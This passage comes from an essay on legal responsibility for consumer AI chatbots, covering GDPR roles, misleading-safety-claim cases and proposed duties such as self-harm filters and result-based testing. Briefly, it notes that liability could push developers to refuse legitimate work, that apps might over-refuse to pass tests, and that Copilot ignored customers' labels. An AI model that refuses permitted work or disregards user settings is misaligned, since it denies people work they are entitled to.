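Data protection law is clearer about who is responsible. Under the GDPR, a company that decides how to use personal data is a controller, and one that only handles it for a customer is a processor. When Tomás uses a chatbot through his own account, the provider is the controller. It needs a legal basis for everything it does with his messages, and it must answer him directly if he asks for a copy or wants them deleted.

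If a family buys the tutoring app, the Lisbon company is normally the controller and the model developer is its processor. The developer must follow the company's instructions and can't decide for itself to train on pupils' messages. If it did, the law would treat it as a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties. If a school buys the app, the school is usually the controller, and both companies work under its instructions.

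Consumers therefore have at least as many legal rights as businesses. The provider is the controller of their data, so it owes them more directly, but it also has much more freedom to choose what happens to that data.

### When a safety claim is misleading

Consumer protection law can apply whether or not a chatbot counts as a product, because it covers what a company tells its customers. In one of the clearest early cases, Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software for summarizing patients' records, had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. Texas investigated whether this was misleading, and in September 2024 the company agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures, though it denied wrongdoing. By the rule for runs without a failure, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its claim.

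In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners could detect weapons in places such as schools, and Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

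States have gone further with general chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix observe that many claims in the eight state suits against OpenAI resemble ones that Meta settled in August 2026. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, nine days after those eight states. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims*, finds the concerns credible but thinks several allegations lack strong evidence or have legal weaknesses.

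These laws work best against precise claims, since it is easier to disprove "one error in 100,000" than "we take safety seriously." A cautious company might respond by publishing fewer numbers. To avoid rewarding that, lawmakers would have to require companies to publish some test results as well as punish them for false ones. California's frontier law does a little of both. It requires reports on new models and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a company to publish how its chatbot responds to a suicidal child.

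### Where new duties could go

Stricter rules for models would be the easiest to enforce, because there are few developers and they have the most expertise. Better training would also improve thousands of products at once. In 2026, several US senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But a developer can't foresee every use, and one that faced prison for its customers' crimes would probably refuse much legitimate work. Regulators can also choose the wrong target, as when the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026 over a dispute that was mainly about a filter.

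Rules for products are better suited to harms that depend on the setting. The Lisbon company knows that its users are children, and it can test the app the way they will use it. But it can't inspect the model, and its six people can't handle as much paperwork as a large bank can. The AI Act reduces the burden on small companies with simpler forms and lower maximum fines, but a child using a small company's app needs as much protection as one using ChatGPT.

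Lawmakers could instead set minimum requirements for all consumer AI products, whatever model they use. The strongest candidates are a tested response to signs of self-harm, confirmation before an agent spends money or gives out an address, and no training on people's chats unless they agree. King and colleagues have recommended the last.

A company could easily satisfy a fixed list without protecting anyone. OpenAI's account of the Raine case implies that ChatGPT would have complied with a rule that only required referrals. A rule that required a result would be better. For example, the Lisbon company could have to show that its app responded appropriately in 300 varied test conversations about self-harm, which is enough to support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. Another model could simulate the pupils, so even a small company could afford the test. The company would still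 need a qualified person to check the marking, and it would have to repeat the test after major changes. Companies might also make their apps refuse too much in order to pass, so the test should include harmless questions, such as one from a pupil writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*.

Another proposal draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 2,000 small companies build children's apps on one developer's model. If each spends €20,000 on its own self-harm filter, the total is €40 million. If the developer builds a good filter for €2 million and each company spends €1,000 checking that it works in its app, the total is €4 million. These numbers are invented, but the developer can probably provide the filter for less because it can spread the cost over many customers.

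The least burdensome arrangement divides the work between the developer and its customers. The developer would turn the filter on by default and tell customers about its weaknesses. The Lisbon company would tell the developer that its users are children, leave the filter on, and test the finished app. A company whose customers are psychiatrists could turn the filter off if it had a good reason. The EU's ban on sexual images already works somewhat like this, since providers that keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website, are expected to do more monitoring.

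There are good objections to this approach too. If 2,000 apps share one filter, a single mistake affects them all, as happened to Microsoft's customers when Copilot ignored their labels. It can also be hard to know in advance who could prevent a harm most cheaply, and after an accident each company has a reason to blame the other. McDermid and colleagues argue that allocating responsibility requires better ways to trace how a model's safety affects that of the system built on it. Until those exist, the law would need a default rule. Probably the best one would make the company selling the finished product responsible for any safeguard its supplier hasn't agreed in writing to provide.

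That rule would give the Lisbon company a reason to ask about the filter before Tomás opened the app. But a small company would still be bargaining with a very large one, so the developer should also have to answer the company's question. When a company runs a model from downloaded weights, there may be no supplier to ask and no filter to turn on. It would then have to provide all the outside safeguards itself or choose a hosting service that provides them.
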